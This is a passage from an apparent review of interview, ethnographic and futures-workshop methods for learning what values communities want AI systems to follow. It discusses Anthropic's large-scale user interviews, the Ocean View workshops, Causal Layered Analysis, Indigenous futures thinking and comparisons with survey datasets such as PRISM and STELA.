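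English-Lueck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a well-known psychology experiment on a high suspension bridge in Canada, which tested whether men would mistake fear for attraction to a woman who approached them. An ethnographer in the same park would also watch the families eating and the busloads of tourists arriving. They think early signs of change often appear in such ordinary activity. English-Lueck has combined Textor's method with this kind of observation to study how technologists in China and workers in Silicon Valley think about the future of their work.

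Fieldwork can also miss people's views of the future, because people going about their day seldom mention a plan that may not affect them for decades. Schweitzer, Povoroznyuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Scenarios and Ethnography* that anthropologists who study large infrastructure usually struggle to elicit views on wider development plans. In Canada and Norway, they had more success by discussing possible futures with groups of residents. An interviewer who wants to know what place villagers think AI should have in their village will probably also have to raise the subject.

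Candy and Kornet treat ethnographic depth as adjustable from project to project. Spending more time with each person means interviewing fewer people, and shopkeepers who would talk for twenty minutes might refuse a whole afternoon. This is sensible, but readers can learn little from the word "ethnographic" in a study's title about how well the researcher knew the place.

Textor also developed the interview questions more fully than the analysis of the interviews. Adams, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating ethnographic futures research with critical realism and grounded theory*, call EFR under-documented and respond to the criticism that methods for building scenarios lack the theoretical depth of established social research. They add grounded theory, in which researchers label passages of the transcripts, compare the labels across interviews and build categories from the comparison,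 to keep the categories close to the participants' own view. They also add critical realism, a philosophy which holds that real social structures exist whether or not anyone describes them correctly. On this basis, researchers can treat claims about the future as conjectures and develop them systematically.

The first addition is the more useful one for value specification. If a researcher reports that villagers value "learning in stages", a developer needs to see which passages led to that label and whether other interviews contradicted it. Grounded theory provides that record, but it doesn't guarantee that a second team would find the same values in the same transcripts. Adams and colleagues also illustrate their method with only one project, which was still under way.

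### Objects that people can react to

People can find it hard to judge a future from a description alone. In Ethnographic Experiential Futures, researchers turn interview accounts into objects or scenes and then ask people how they react. Candy and Kornet derived the method from five earlier projects, two of which used Textor's interview. In its five steps, researchers record the futures people already have in mind (map), add alternatives if they want to widen the range (multiply), make something that represents a future (mediate), put it where people will encounter it (mount), and record the responses (map again).

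Kornet's own project, *Causing An Effect* (2015), supplied the model and is also an example of EFR in an Indigenous community. She interviewed three environmental activists, from Sarnia in Ontario, the nearby Aamjiwnaang First Nation, and Love Canal in New York State. Kornet grew up near Chemical Valley, a district south of Sarnia that houses about 40% of Canada's petrochemical industry. She asked the activists what they hoped for, feared and expected, then made objects from those futures, including some based on an industrial accident they feared and on environmental laws they hoped the authorities would enforce. She exhibited the objects in Toronto and recorded the responses of visitors and some of the activists.

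The project shows that an EFR interview can give a designer concrete material. But it is weak evidence of what the people of Aamjiwnaang want, since it presents one activist's view of the nation's future. Kornet also chose people who were already campaigning, and they had probably thought about the future more than most of their neighbours.

In another of the five projects, Stuart Candy and Jake Dunagan interviewed residents and business owners in Honolulu's Chinatown. They heard worries about gentrification that people seldom expressed in public, so they put up signs in the streets announcing the arrival of Starbucks and luxury apartments. Passers-by could respond to the signs without first describing a future of their own. Maggie Greyson, a designer, asked people for an unexpected future as well as the usual three. Candy (2017), in *Ethnographic Experiential Futures*, notes that this departs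 from Textor's method, which aims only to describe what people already think. An interviewer who wants to combine the two approaches should ask for the unexpected future last, so that it doesn't influence the other three.

In work on AI, the object could be a mock conversation. A researcher could show the grandmother three replies to the girl's question, each based on something the grandmother had said, and ask her what was wrong with them. This resembles a pairwise comparison, with the advantage that the replies come from her account rather than from a model's usual range of answers. She might see at once that a reply was too cold, or that it named the aunt to a stranger. The researcher would still need to find out whether she objected to the idea or the wording, because whoever writes the conversation has to add details that nobody mentioned in the interview.

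### Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. It had first tried the tool, Anthropic Interviewer, in 1,250 interviews with professionals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in one week, in 70 languages. The participants had already chosen to use Claude, so their answers do not represent the general public in those countries.

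One participant, a software developer, published a transcript of his interview in the blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508* (2026). The interviewer told him to expect 10 to 15 minutes of questions and first asked what he had last used a chatbot for. It then asked what he would have AI help with in his life if he could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. Finally, it asked how AI might be developed in ways that went against his vision or values, and whether he wanted to add anything. It also asked follow-up questions based on his answers.

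These questions cover what people want and fear, but none separately covers what they expect. The magic wand question also dropped Textor's condition that the good future be plausible. That may have freed people to wish for more, but a developer learns less about what they would accept in practice. The wand question and the one about AI's progress both imply that in a good future AI does more for the person. The grandmother could have answered that AI should send the girl to her aunt, but the wording would not have prompted that answer. The interviewer also asked people not to share health details or identifiable information about others. This protects privacy, but it might have discouraged her from mentioning the aunt or a death in the family.

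The follow-up questions seem to have uncovered reasons that first answers alone would have missed. Many people began by talking about productivity, then talked about life outside work when the interviewer asked what productivity would make possible. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. The question itself may have caused some of this shift, since few people who are asked why they want efficiency will say they want it for its own sake.

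Claude then assigned each person's main wish to one of nine categories, the largest of which were professional excellence (18.8%), personal transformation (13.7%) and life management (13.5%). A person could have several concerns, and the average was 2.3. The most common concerns were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). These figures depend on the coding scheme. For example, the share for unreliability rose to 37% when Claude looked for substantive mentions of it anywhere in the interview.

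How a question is asked also affects which hopes come first. In a survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic asked people to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% picked curing disease. In the interviews, only 9.4% had a main wish that concerned society at large, such as ending disease or poverty. The samples and the number of choices differ, but people asked what AI could do for them will naturally talk less about curing other people.

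People's wishes differed somewhat by region. Learning was the main wish of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% overall, although the Central Asian figure comes from fewer than a thousand people. Starting a business appealed most in regions such as Africa, South and Central Asia and Latin America, where people hoped AI would make up for a lack of funding. North Americans and people in Oceania were especially likely to want help managing their lives. People in East Asia were the most likely to want personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%).

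Anthropic writes that people in the West worry about who controls AI, while people in East Asia worry about what using it does to them. The first claim has reasonable support, since surveillance and privacy concerned 17% of people in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia. The second rests on smaller differences. Cognitive atrophy, the loss of mental skills through reliance on AI, was mentioned by 18% of people in East Asia and 16% worldwide. Overall attitudes were similar across countries, with two thirds of all participants positive about AI on balance and at least 60% in every country.

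A category label can hide people's reasons for wanting something, as happened with the East Asian answers about money. When researchers read the quotations, they found that people often connected financial independence with duties to their family. One Korean user wanted money to look after their parents in retirement. A developer who saw only the label might build a financial coach that treats money sent to parents as unnecessary spending. Reading the quotations corrected this misunderstanding, but the researchers read only a selection that Claude had helped to choose.

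Claude had a part in every stage. According to Anthropic's description of the tool, Claude drafts the interview guide from the researchers' goals, conducts the interviews and helps to analyse them. The researchers revise the guide and check Claude's interpretation. If Claude tends to misread an obligation to parents as a wish for independence, it could do so both when choosing a follow-up question and when coding the answer, and the two errors would look like agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that language models write mostly secular, self-expressive answers. This doesn't show that models also misread people in that direction, but it is a reason to test whether they do. Human coders from several countries could label a sample of transcripts without seeing Claude's labels.

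The interviews contain only what each person noticed and chose to report, so coding them cannot replace observation. Half of the participants mentioned that AI saves time, while a French freelancer said that the balance of work and rest had not changed at all. Someone who observed such people for a few weeks could see whether they spent the saved time with their children or on another client.

There were enough interviews to measure which attitudes go together. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic acknowledges that asking people about their hopes and then about threats to those hopes encourages them to pair the two, but notes that the strength of the pairing varied across the five subjects it examined.

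### Influence, idealised answers and borrowed futures

The published transcript shows how an interviewer can reinforce an interviewee's metaphor. The developer compared himself once to the conductor of a symphony. The interviewer called this "a powerful image" and used the word "conductor" in six more places. The developer did not use it again until a blog post he wrote three months later, in which he still wanted to be the conductor. The comparison was his own, but a researcher who counted how often it came up would overestimate its importance. The developer told his most personal story, about a chatbot that had encouraged him to dwell on his insecurities during an illness, only when the interviewer asked whether there was anything else.

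Human interviewers lead people too, and a villager may have practical reasons to please a visitor from a university. In *Futures thinking as collaborative practice in anthropology*, van Voorst (2025) argues that futures methods can make research less one-sided but require careful attention to power. As simple checks, interviewers can avoid praising answers, analysts can mark who introduced each idea, and a second interviewer, perhaps from the community, can repeat some interviews. With an AI interviewer, researchers could also give a random half of participants a differently worded prompt and see whether the answers change.

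Idealised answers are harder to detect, because the interviewer has asked for an ideal. People may describe a village where everyone visits their aunts and leave out who does the cooking. Sools recommends asking what happened on a particular day and having people look back on the future as if it had already arrived. She and her colleagues used this approach to collect more than 100 letters from the future before Greece's 2015 referendum on the terms of an international bailout. They asked people to describe the life they desired after a yes or a no vote, but one 22-year-old man wrote to himself as someone who had meant to vote no, lost his nerve in the voting booth, and three years later lay awake in his childhood bedroom. The scene shows how much he valued courage, which a general question about the economy might not have revealed.

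Sools also finds that people censor themselves, which can keep less conventional wishes out of an interview. An interviewer who presses too hard for realism will make this worse. It is safer to let people finish their account and only then ask who does the work in it, how that work burdens them and whether anyone lives that way now. Time in the field is a further check, as with the aunt's recordings.

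Some of the futures people describe come from films, advertisements or executives' speeches. Jeffery and colleagues list "official futures" among the things that make it hard to think about the future, and English-Lueck and colleagues argue that the versions in the mass media tend to favour people who already have power and wealth. The simplest way to check for this influence is to ask people where their picture of the future came from. For example, the interviewer asked the developer whether he had already seen AI systems ignore what people wanted. The developer said not explicitly, and mentioned what AI "thought leaders" post online.

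Anthropic's coding included a version of this check, separating people who had experienced or directly observed a benefit or harm from those who anticipated it. News reports did not count as experience. Of all the people interviewed, 18% raised economic displacement: 4% had experienced or observed it, and 14% expected it. An expectation may still be well founded, and a person can sincerely want a future they first saw in a film. But if ten villagers who watched the same television series describe the same robot nurse, the researcher should not count their answers as ten independent accounts of what the village wants.

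## Running a futures workshop with a community

In a futures workshop, neighbours who want incompatible things find this out themselves, while they can still explain, bargain or change their minds. An interviewer, who hears about one person's future at a time, may notice the conflict only when comparing transcripts. The workshop group may end up with a future that several people have argued over and can all live with, or with one that a confident speaker wanted and nobody cared to oppose.

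### The future workshop

The writer Robert Jungk was active in the anti-nuclear movement from the 1950s and noticed that people often got no further than criticising. According to Bayer (2026), in *Transformatives Lernen durch die Methode „Zukunftswerkstatt“ nach Robert Jungk*, he was also impressed by the reformer Danilo Dolci, who talked to ordinary people in Sicily about what a good life would be. Jungk and Norbert Müllert designed the future workshop to take a group from complaints to a plan.

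The organisers start with a question that people can answer from experience, such as how a local clinic should use AI. A thorough workshop takes about a day, with two facilitators and at most 20 to 25 participants. The facilitators keep their introduction short, because the method relies on what participants already know.

In the critique phase, participants list whatever bothers them. HIIG's *Criticise your utopia* (2022), a research institute's manual for workshops on digital life, recommends that they start from their own subjective concerns. Participedia's *Future Workshop* describes a version in which people write their criticisms on cards and sort them on a pin board. Bayer has each person put a few sticky dots on the criticisms that matter most to them, which narrows the list to two to four problems.

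In the fantasy phase, the group turns each problem into its opposite. "Nobody at the clinic has time for us" becomes a clinic where the staff always have time, and people work out what a day there would be like. *Future Workshop*, a guide from the Thünen Institute (a German federal research institute), rules out remarks such as "That's impossible!" at this stage. In the implementation phase, the group looks for obstacles and similar projects, picks one idea and plans how to carry it out.

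This design is meant to reach the needs behind people's complaints. For value specification, the pairs of complaints and ideals are probably more useful than the final plan, since they show what people want AI to protect or fix. But people rarely complain about what already works. For example, the group may not think to mention that the clinic's receptionist knows everyone by name until a chatbot has taken over the job.

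### Backcasting

In backcasting, a group describes a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* to discuss open AI, meaning systems whose models, code or data other people can inspect and reuse. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them academics. Participants pictured the world they wanted in ten years' time, proposed actions, and then listed the research those actions would need.

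The visions had much in common, including shared prosperity, human connection, democratic control of AI and care for the environment. The proposals for achieving them were harder to reconcile. Some would legally require companies to open their models, while others would limit openness where it could cause harm.

Backcasting therefore helps reveal priorities that a vision can leave unstated. In the invented fishing village, everybody might agree that a girl who asks an AI about the burial songs should end up learning them from her aunt. Working backwards, they would have to decide who does the aunt's other work while she teaches, and what the AI should do in a year when no aunt is free. A developer who collected only the visions would overestimate how much people agreed. However, Smith and colleagues mostly inferred the conflicts from contradictory proposals rather than open argument, so participants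 may not have seen all of them as conflicts.

### Causal Layered Analysis

The futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah devised Causal Layered Analysis to uncover the assumptions beneath a problem by having participants describe it at four levels. Inayatullah (1998), in *Causal Layered Analysis*, gives the example of a 1993 workshop in Thailand on Bangkok's traffic.

The top level is the litany, the headlines and complaints that people repeat without question. At this level, the problem was traffic and pollution, and the solution was to hire transport consultants. At the level of social causes, the problem was too few roads, and the solution was to build more. At the level of worldview, participants blamed Thailand's model of industrial growth and an attitude, inherited from colonialism, that city people were better than country people. Their solution was to decentralise the economy so that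 people would not feel they had to leave home. The deepest level is myth and metaphor, the stories and images that give a worldview its emotional force. Participants wanted new images of what it means to be Thai that would honour farming and local self-reliance.

A group that goes through the levels ends up with several ways to frame the issue, each with its own solutions. Each level also suggests different people who should act, from governments and companies at the top to leaders and artists at the bottom. If the issue is pupils getting chatbots to write their essays, the group might see cheating at the first level, overworked teachers at the second, and a belief that school is a contest for grades at the third. The image beneath that belief might be a race. A chatbot that refuses to write essays addresses the cheating, but parents who object to the race may care more about whether the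 chatbot helps pupils work together.

The method is meant to reach the values that people take most for granted, and its findings about them depend heavily on who interprets them. Inayatullah also warns that a group can keep finding layers of meaning and never decide anything. His least satisfying workshop was with senior managers at an Australian university, who were discussing a cut in government funding. They could hardly get beyond administrative and financial thinking because their jobs depended on thinking that way. Staff at an AI company might have the same difficulty with the question of whether people need a chatbot at all.

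Facilitators also bring their own metaphors, so it is safer to ask participants for an image than to offer one. Inayatullah found that a fork in the road, a common image of the future in the West, rarely made sense to workshop participants elsewhere. People in Asia and the Pacific spoke of a tree, a carpet that God weaves, a coconut, and a car with a blindfolded driver. *Myth in CLA* argues that even the word "myth" needs care in Chinese settings and proposes replacing it with two terms, one for core beliefs and one for heroic myths.

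### Participatory speculative design

In participatory speculative design, participants make something from a possible future, such as a mock app, a shop sign or a performance, and then discuss it. The facilitators supply materials and a what-if question, and the group makes the objects and explains its choices. By contrast, Kornet made the objects in her project herself, from what the activists had told her, and the researchers in the Arctic scenario workshops brought futures for residents to discuss.

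Drawing a machine is meant to bring out standards that people apply but don't state. Someone who has never thought about how a machine should talk has to decide when they draw its mouth and choose what it says.

### Three Saturdays in Ocean View

Ocean View is a poor township on the edge of Cape Town. South Africa's apartheid government established it in 1968 for people it had classified as "Coloured" and forced out of nearby areas. Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues ran three workshops there with Art Vibrations, a local youth arts organisation, and described them in *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (2026). Two of the organisation's leaders helped plan and run the workshops and co-authored the paper. The organisers recruited 24 participants through existing relationships. They were aged 17 to 60 and included teachers, dancers, home farmers and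 parents. Each workshop lasted six to seven hours.

At the first workshop, on 19 October 2024, participants began by saying what AI meant to them. The researchers then introduced chatbots and voice automation. Three artists, who had not been briefed on how AI works, presented their impressions of it: a robot-like dance, an AI-generated rap and an abstract painting of AI as infinite. Before designing anything, participants also tried Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, a farming chatbot and a video generator, and saw an AI-managed system for growing plants without soil.

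Eighteen people came to the second workshop, on 30 November. The artists opened with TON-AI, a robot that teaches dance, and NA-AIm, an assistant that speaks Afrikaaps. Most participants spoke Afrikaaps at home. Some people consider it a dialect of Afrikaans and others a separate language. Three groups then each received a what-if question. One group designed a front door with a fingerprint scanner that warns the household when someone tries to get in. The education group designed StreetWise, an app that would talk people through school and job applications in Afrikaaps, work offline and print out a plan. The farming group designed a system to clean dishwater and send it to the crops.

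Only 12 people came to the last workshop, on 22 February 2025. The artists showed Fit Bot, an exercise coach, and Jongetjie ("young man"), a chatbot that answers local questions in Afrikaaps, such as when the next pension payment is due. Two groups then each designed an AI system to help with problems people face in Ocean View. One system, AlvinBot, would be an offline guide to services that also offers lessons and writes CVs. The other, Dinges, would be a translator that takes cultural context into account. It would speak in a male or female voice and help with government services, navigation and local events. People had dropped out mainly because of caring duties and irregular working hours, so the final designs may underrepresent those with such commitments.

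### What people valued and what they designed

A developer who read only about the designs might conclude that Ocean View wants more apps. The reasons people gave are more informative.

| What participants valued | What they said | What the groups or artists designed |
|---|---|---|
| Their own language | An educational app would be pointless without Afrikaaps | NA-AIm, Jongetjie, StreetWise, Dinges |
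| Safety at home | They don't know whether to open the door at 2 a.m. | Fingerprint door lock with alerts |
| Basic needs before gadgets | "R50 towards the robot or R50 towards bread?" | AlvinBot and StreetWise, which work offline |
| Work and schooling within reach | Job sites should offer jobs nearby, and teenagers leave school to support their families | CV generator, offline lessons |
| Not wasting water | Dishwater and rain from the gutters could feed plants | AI-powered water filter |
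| Passion in art | AI takes the passion out of it | None (TON-AI would teach dance by robot) |
| Elders' guidance | Older people have wisdom and would lose their role | None |

The best evidence that these values were the participants' own is that some answers departed from the question. One group was asked about work-life balance but talked about emergencies and strangers at the door. The education group was asked about a global network of students and teachers but talked about finding work close to home and the township's single high school.

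In other cases, part of the answer was already in the question. The farming group was asked to imagine a farm that used AI and connected devices, and its design included an AI filter. The ideas people raised in discussion, such as planting in the gutters and reusing dishwater, need no AI. After a first day spent largely on chatbots and voice tools, the final designs were a digital guide and a talking translator. Oluwatuyi and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on AI could steer people towards technological solutions, and they recommend more open-ended questions.

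The enthusiasm for Afrikaaps is harder to judge. The education group asked for an Afrikaaps assistant, but the artists had presented one earlier that day. The artists were also participants, so the idea came from within the workshop, but later designs that repeated it are not independent evidence of how many people wanted it.

One woman feared that older people would become "valueless" if AI grew smarter, because young people normally learn from their elders' mistakes. None of the designs reflected this worry of the older participants. AlvinBot, a trusted guide, might even take over part of the elders' role. A developer could learn more from the worry than from AlvinBot. For example, an assistant could suggest an older person to talk to when a young person asks for advice about life.

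The published account leaves out some of the participants' reasons. For the second workshop, the researchers kept the ideas and quotations that contributed to each group's chosen design, but for the third they reported only the designs and the services each would provide. Anyone running such a workshop to learn about values should keep the rejected ideas as well.

### Indigenous futures methods and the critique of linear time

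Indigenous futures thinking covers many ways in which Indigenous people picture the future from their own histories and obligations, often to ancestors and descendants as well as to the living. Published research on public workshops includes little of this thinking. Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen (2024), in *Public participation in futuring*, reviewed 85 accounts of futures projects with members of the public and found seven that involved Indigenous people, including Māori in New Zealand and a Sami village in Sweden. The review covered only English-language journals, so it would have missed most of what communities organise for themselves.

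Some existing methods let a community set its own aims. In target-seeking scenario planning, a group first sets a goal and then compares ways to reach it. An Indigenous nation might set the goal that every child can talk with their grandparents in the nation's language. It could then compare an AI tutor with paying elders to teach, and reject the tutor if children would practise with a machine instead of their grandparents. The nation's authority depends on setting the goal itself, because if a developer arrives with the goal of building a tutor, the nation can only discuss how to build it.

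A more basic objection is to how speculative design treats time. Futures researchers often draw the future as a cone that widens from the present, with smaller cones inside for what is likely or desirable. In *Speculative Design in Spiraling Time*, Eschrich, McMullen and Sterman (2025) argue that speculative design has inherited this picture. Time runs forward into an open future, and a design matters because of how possible and desirable its future is. They trace the picture to the secular sense of time that emerged with modern capitalism, and doubt that it suits Indigenous work.

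Their alternative comes from the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, who describes "spiraling time", in which people live alongside both their ancestors and their descendants. People can then ask how earlier and later generations would understand a present situation and what they would advise. Whyte also points out that colonialism has severely restricted what Indigenous societies can decide for themselves, and that the present would have looked like dystopian science fiction to their ancestors. When a facilitator asks people to imagine a disaster twenty years ahead, some may think it has already happened.

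In a 2023 study, *Ancestral and Cultural Futuring*, Chris Muashekele and colleagues tried speculative design with ovaHimba participants in Namibia, who stressed the influence of ancestors on the future and were sceptical about speculating. The researchers took conversations between older and younger people as a failure to speculate in the usual way. Eschrich and colleagues think these conversations may have been a successful form of Indigenous speculation.

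That is a plausible rereading, but Eschrich and colleagues base it on the published study and have not tested it with ovaHimba people. They say that they are not Indigenous and that how far outsiders should borrow the idea is an open question. Muashekele and colleagues had already proposed using speculative design as a space for negotiation and reflection, so the two teams' positions are similar. Whyte does not rule out linear thinking. An Indigenous community may have an ordinary ten-year plan, and a facilitator who insisted on spirals would be imposing a picture of time, as would one who insisted on the cone.

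A facilitator can ask which generations should have a say before asking about any particular year. In the fishing village, the facilitator might ask what the grandmother's grandmother would have said to a child who asked a machine for a burial song. A developer may learn from the answer who has the right to teach the song, even if the answer doesn't describe 2045.

Such questions don't always work in other communities. Singh's *Alternative futures methods* describes a project in which researchers from New Zealand, Egypt, India, Mexico and Uganda collected local ideas about time, trust, agency and stewardship. Participants at a workshop in Dubai expected methods they could apply directly to their own work and were surprised to get open-ended material for reflection. A developer who wants an "Indigenous method" to apply everywhere is likely to be disappointed too, since much of its value depends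 on who is asking whom.

### Steering, group pressure and empty invitations

Facilitators choose the question, the examples and the moment to move on, so they can steer a group without meaning to. Bayer acknowledges that facilitators sometimes have to cut off an interesting debate to get through all three phases. They also have to give some information about the subject, because people need to know something about it before they can criticise it. Before Bayer's workshops on making schools more sustainable, pupils attended a separate session on the climate crisis. A week later they had forgotten some of it, so Bayer went back over the points they were unsure of without lecturing.

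A workshop about AI should probably let people criticise the present and imagine a good life before anyone demonstrates a chatbot. Facilitators can then ask where AI belongs in that life, if anywhere. Ocean View had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the order matters, but researchers could find out by randomly choosing half of the groups to see the tools first.

Another option is to train local people as facilitators, as one project in Barendregt and colleagues' review did. They may notice when a question makes no sense to their neighbours, though they too have influence over participants. AlvinBot shares a name with Alvin Castro, the founder of Art Vibrations, which suggests that people were thinking a lot about the organisation.

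Groups, like interviewees, may borrow their futures from films. Ocean View's artists came up with a robot-like dance, a robot dance teacher and a virtual gym coach. TON-AI came from a practical wish to help people who can't get to dance practice. A facilitator can bring out such a wish by asking what the robot would be for and what people would do if it never arrived. The future workshop method helps by starting the fantasies from the group's own complaints. Inayatullah, who invented Causal Layered Analysis, reports that it makes scenarios more varied, but this is his impression from running workshops. In Ocean View, the designs became more practical once the question was about local problems, but this is weak evidence because half of the participants had left by then.

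Confident people talk more, and others may go along with them. Written cards let everyone contribute before anyone speaks, and Jungk and Müllert's method includes a rule that everyone gets a turn. Small groups also help, but they don't remove differences in rank. When Bayer's pupils had to criticise their school, they joked about it until the teacher in the room encouraged them to go on. A teacher they distrusted could easily have had the opposite effect.

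People who place sticky dots in full view can copy each other's votes, and a complaint that matters enormously to two people may drop off the shortlist. Facilitators can collect the votes privately and keep every card. Smith and colleagues went further and did not seek consensus, citing research which found that seeking it suppresses minority views. Their results included contradictory proposals, but without a second workshop that aimed for agreement, we can't tell how many of these would have been lost.

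Good facilitation doesn't help if the organisers have already made up their minds. Barendregt and colleagues used Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of participation" to sort their 85 projects by how much power participants had. In 44 projects, people could speak but had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. Only 16 gave participants real power, and the other 25, mostly research or teaching projects, did not fit the scale. The sorting is rough and probably overstates participants' power, because projects that fitted two rungs went on the higher one. In one set of scenario workshops on urban living, residents, officials and business people discussed ideas as equals, but afterwards only the local council could act on those ideas.

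This can do harm even when the workshop itself goes well. In *The Phoenix of Futures*, Turbitt (2026), who works in Scottish further education, asks what happens to people's hope when they imagine futures they have no power to create. Turbitt tried several futures methods over six weeks and found that hope and a sense of agency often rose and fell independently. One person's diary can't establish a general pattern, but a community that has described the AI it wants and never hears back has good reason to refuse the next invitation.

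The remedy is to give participants some control over the process and its results. In Korneuburg, Austria, residents persuaded the town government to write a planning statement with them, and kept much of the control through a steering committee that could vote on the project. In another project, citizens set out a vision, experts analysed it, and citizens then checked the final recommendations. Such roles take time and are often unpaid, which can drive away the people who are hardest to recruit. Barendregt and colleagues found that participants in some projects later carried out their own ideas, but they think long-term studies are needed to show how much participation changes policy.

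An AI company could follow these examples by announcing before the workshop which rules it is prepared to change and letting participants check the draft rules afterwards. Google funded the Ocean View study, but the researchers, not Google, plan to develop an Afrikaaps language model and build some of the chatbots.

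## Testing whether interviews and workshops find values that the other methods miss

Of the 1,500 people who wrote down how an AI should behave for the PRISM dataset, one asked for it to honour elders. In the Ocean View workshops, which had only 24 participants, older people worried about losing their role to AI. The workshop method itself may have contributed little to this difference. The people in Ocean View all lived in one township, had most of a day to talk, and were discussing their own families and streets, and any of these could explain it.

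### Four meanings of "miss"

The simplest reason the other methods miss a value is that researchers never asked about it. A questionnaire may have no item about elders, and pairwise comparison has the same gap, called the candidate-set problem, when none of the options express the value. To show that a value was missed this way, researchers would have to hear people raise it unprompted, then add it to the questionnaire and see whether many others endorse it. Without the second step, they could mistake one talkative person's concern for a gap in the survey.

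Even a question on the right subject can also miss a value if the value doesn't fit the answer format. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that this can happen with pairwise choices. Suppose a rule gives two equally useful goods, one at a time, to Ann or Ben, and someone wants each of them to get one. If asked who should get the first good, this person would choose Ann if the second will go to Ben, and Ben if the second will go to Ann. The question doesn't say who will get the second good, so the two reasons cancel out and the wish for an even split has no effect on the choice. The same happens when the question is about the second good. More data wouldn't help, because an otherwise similar person who didn't care about even splits would answer the same way.

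The same can happen with proportionality (each group should get a certain share) and equal treatment (the rule should treat similar cases the same way). For example, someone who wants a chatbot to be equally hard on every political party could not show this by choosing between two answers about one party. The proof covers cases in which the reasons balance exactly. In less extreme cases, the choices partly reflect the value, but a model that scores each answer separately can misrepresent it. We would have evidence of such a gap if people stated the value clearly and chose between whole policies accordingly, but their case-by-case choices looked like everyone else's.

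Sometimes a value is present in the raw data but lost when researchers combine people's answers. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each prompt, then to rate criteria for a good answer and add their own if they wished. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria included both explaining the Islamic context in which people accept the practice and avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The researchers then made a shorter version of the dataset, with at most four compatible and highly rated criteria per prompt, which left out the Islamic context. Developers can find and recover a value lost this way by going back to the individual answers, without interviewing anyone.

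Finally, people may have no settled view on a question until they have thought or talked about it. Smart and colleagues found that 53% of the alignment papers they reviewed treated values as static. A change of mind during a discussion is weak evidence that someone has formed a new value, because they may be going along with the group, and people often answer differently the second time even without a discussion. The evidence would be stronger if they gave the new answer in private several weeks later, and if people who answered twice without any discussion changed less. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) offers weaker evidence. Respondents to a survey run by a language model could compare their answers with those of their peers, and one said that this "makes me reconsider the options". That person was reflecting, but may have kept the same values.

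### What 1,500 people wrote in their own words

The PRISM survey asked people to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the answers. One researcher read all of them and sorted what people wanted into categories adapted from an existing list of values. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and a language model coded all of them for comparison.

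Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by helpfulness or friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%). Some of those who asked for truth wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves. Others wanted expert consensus or cited sources, and a smaller group mentioned methods such as peer review. Some wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. An answer that satisfies one of these groups may look dishonest to another. One participant asked about the safety of Covid vaccines and considered the factually correct replies propaganda.

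These answers show three of the four kinds of gap. PRISM's rating questions did not cover what people meant by a factual model. On other subjects, the risk comes from averaging people's views, because a single reward model fitted to everybody would tend to follow the larger group. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Guardrails, the restrictions that stop a model from producing certain content, came up in 11% of answers, of which 65% were in favour and 23% against.

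Written answers let people attach conditions to their wishes. One person wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", which a choice between two answers cannot capture unless the researchers also vary whether the user has asked the AI to sound human. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that people often distinguished what AI should do by default from what it should do on request. The category that includes both such conditions and requests for personalisation covers 12% of answers. But the survey question asked how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so not everyone made the distinction unprompted.

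The answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant spent 13 minutes on the whole survey of about 20 questions. Nobody asked follow-up questions or saw how the participants lived, so this is open-text survey data and falls well short of ethnography. The two human coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about helpfulness and friendship and about customisation, so those percentages are less reliable. Most people who asked for truth only used words like "factual" or "accurate", so the competing definitions of truth come from the minority who went into detail.

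Open-text answers can also miss values. No respondent asked for AI to support a sense of belonging or meaning in life, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may leave out whatever they take for granted. An interviewer could have asked about belonging and meaning.

### Focus groups against developers' rules

An older study, *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), compared what communities asked for with what developers had written. Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups in the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants came from four historically marginalised groups: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

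Experts on online hate speech listed themes relevant to each group. A language model then played both a hostile user and a chatbot to produce hundreds of conversations for each theme. The researchers chose six to ten conversations for each session that they expected people to find ambiguous. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate the chatbot's replies were and gave their reasons. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes in groups of four to six, and anonymously rated each conversation again.

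In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says they would probably be eligible, but when it learns that they have worked as an engineer for five years, it tells them they no longer count as underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't determine this and directed the user to someone who could.

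Two researchers turned comments like this into rules. For example, from the comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. They merged similar rules, and four outside experts checked that the wording was faithful to what participants had said. The researchers then categorised the resulting 38 rules and the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Some rules belong to more than one category, so the percentages below are shares of all classifications.

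| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
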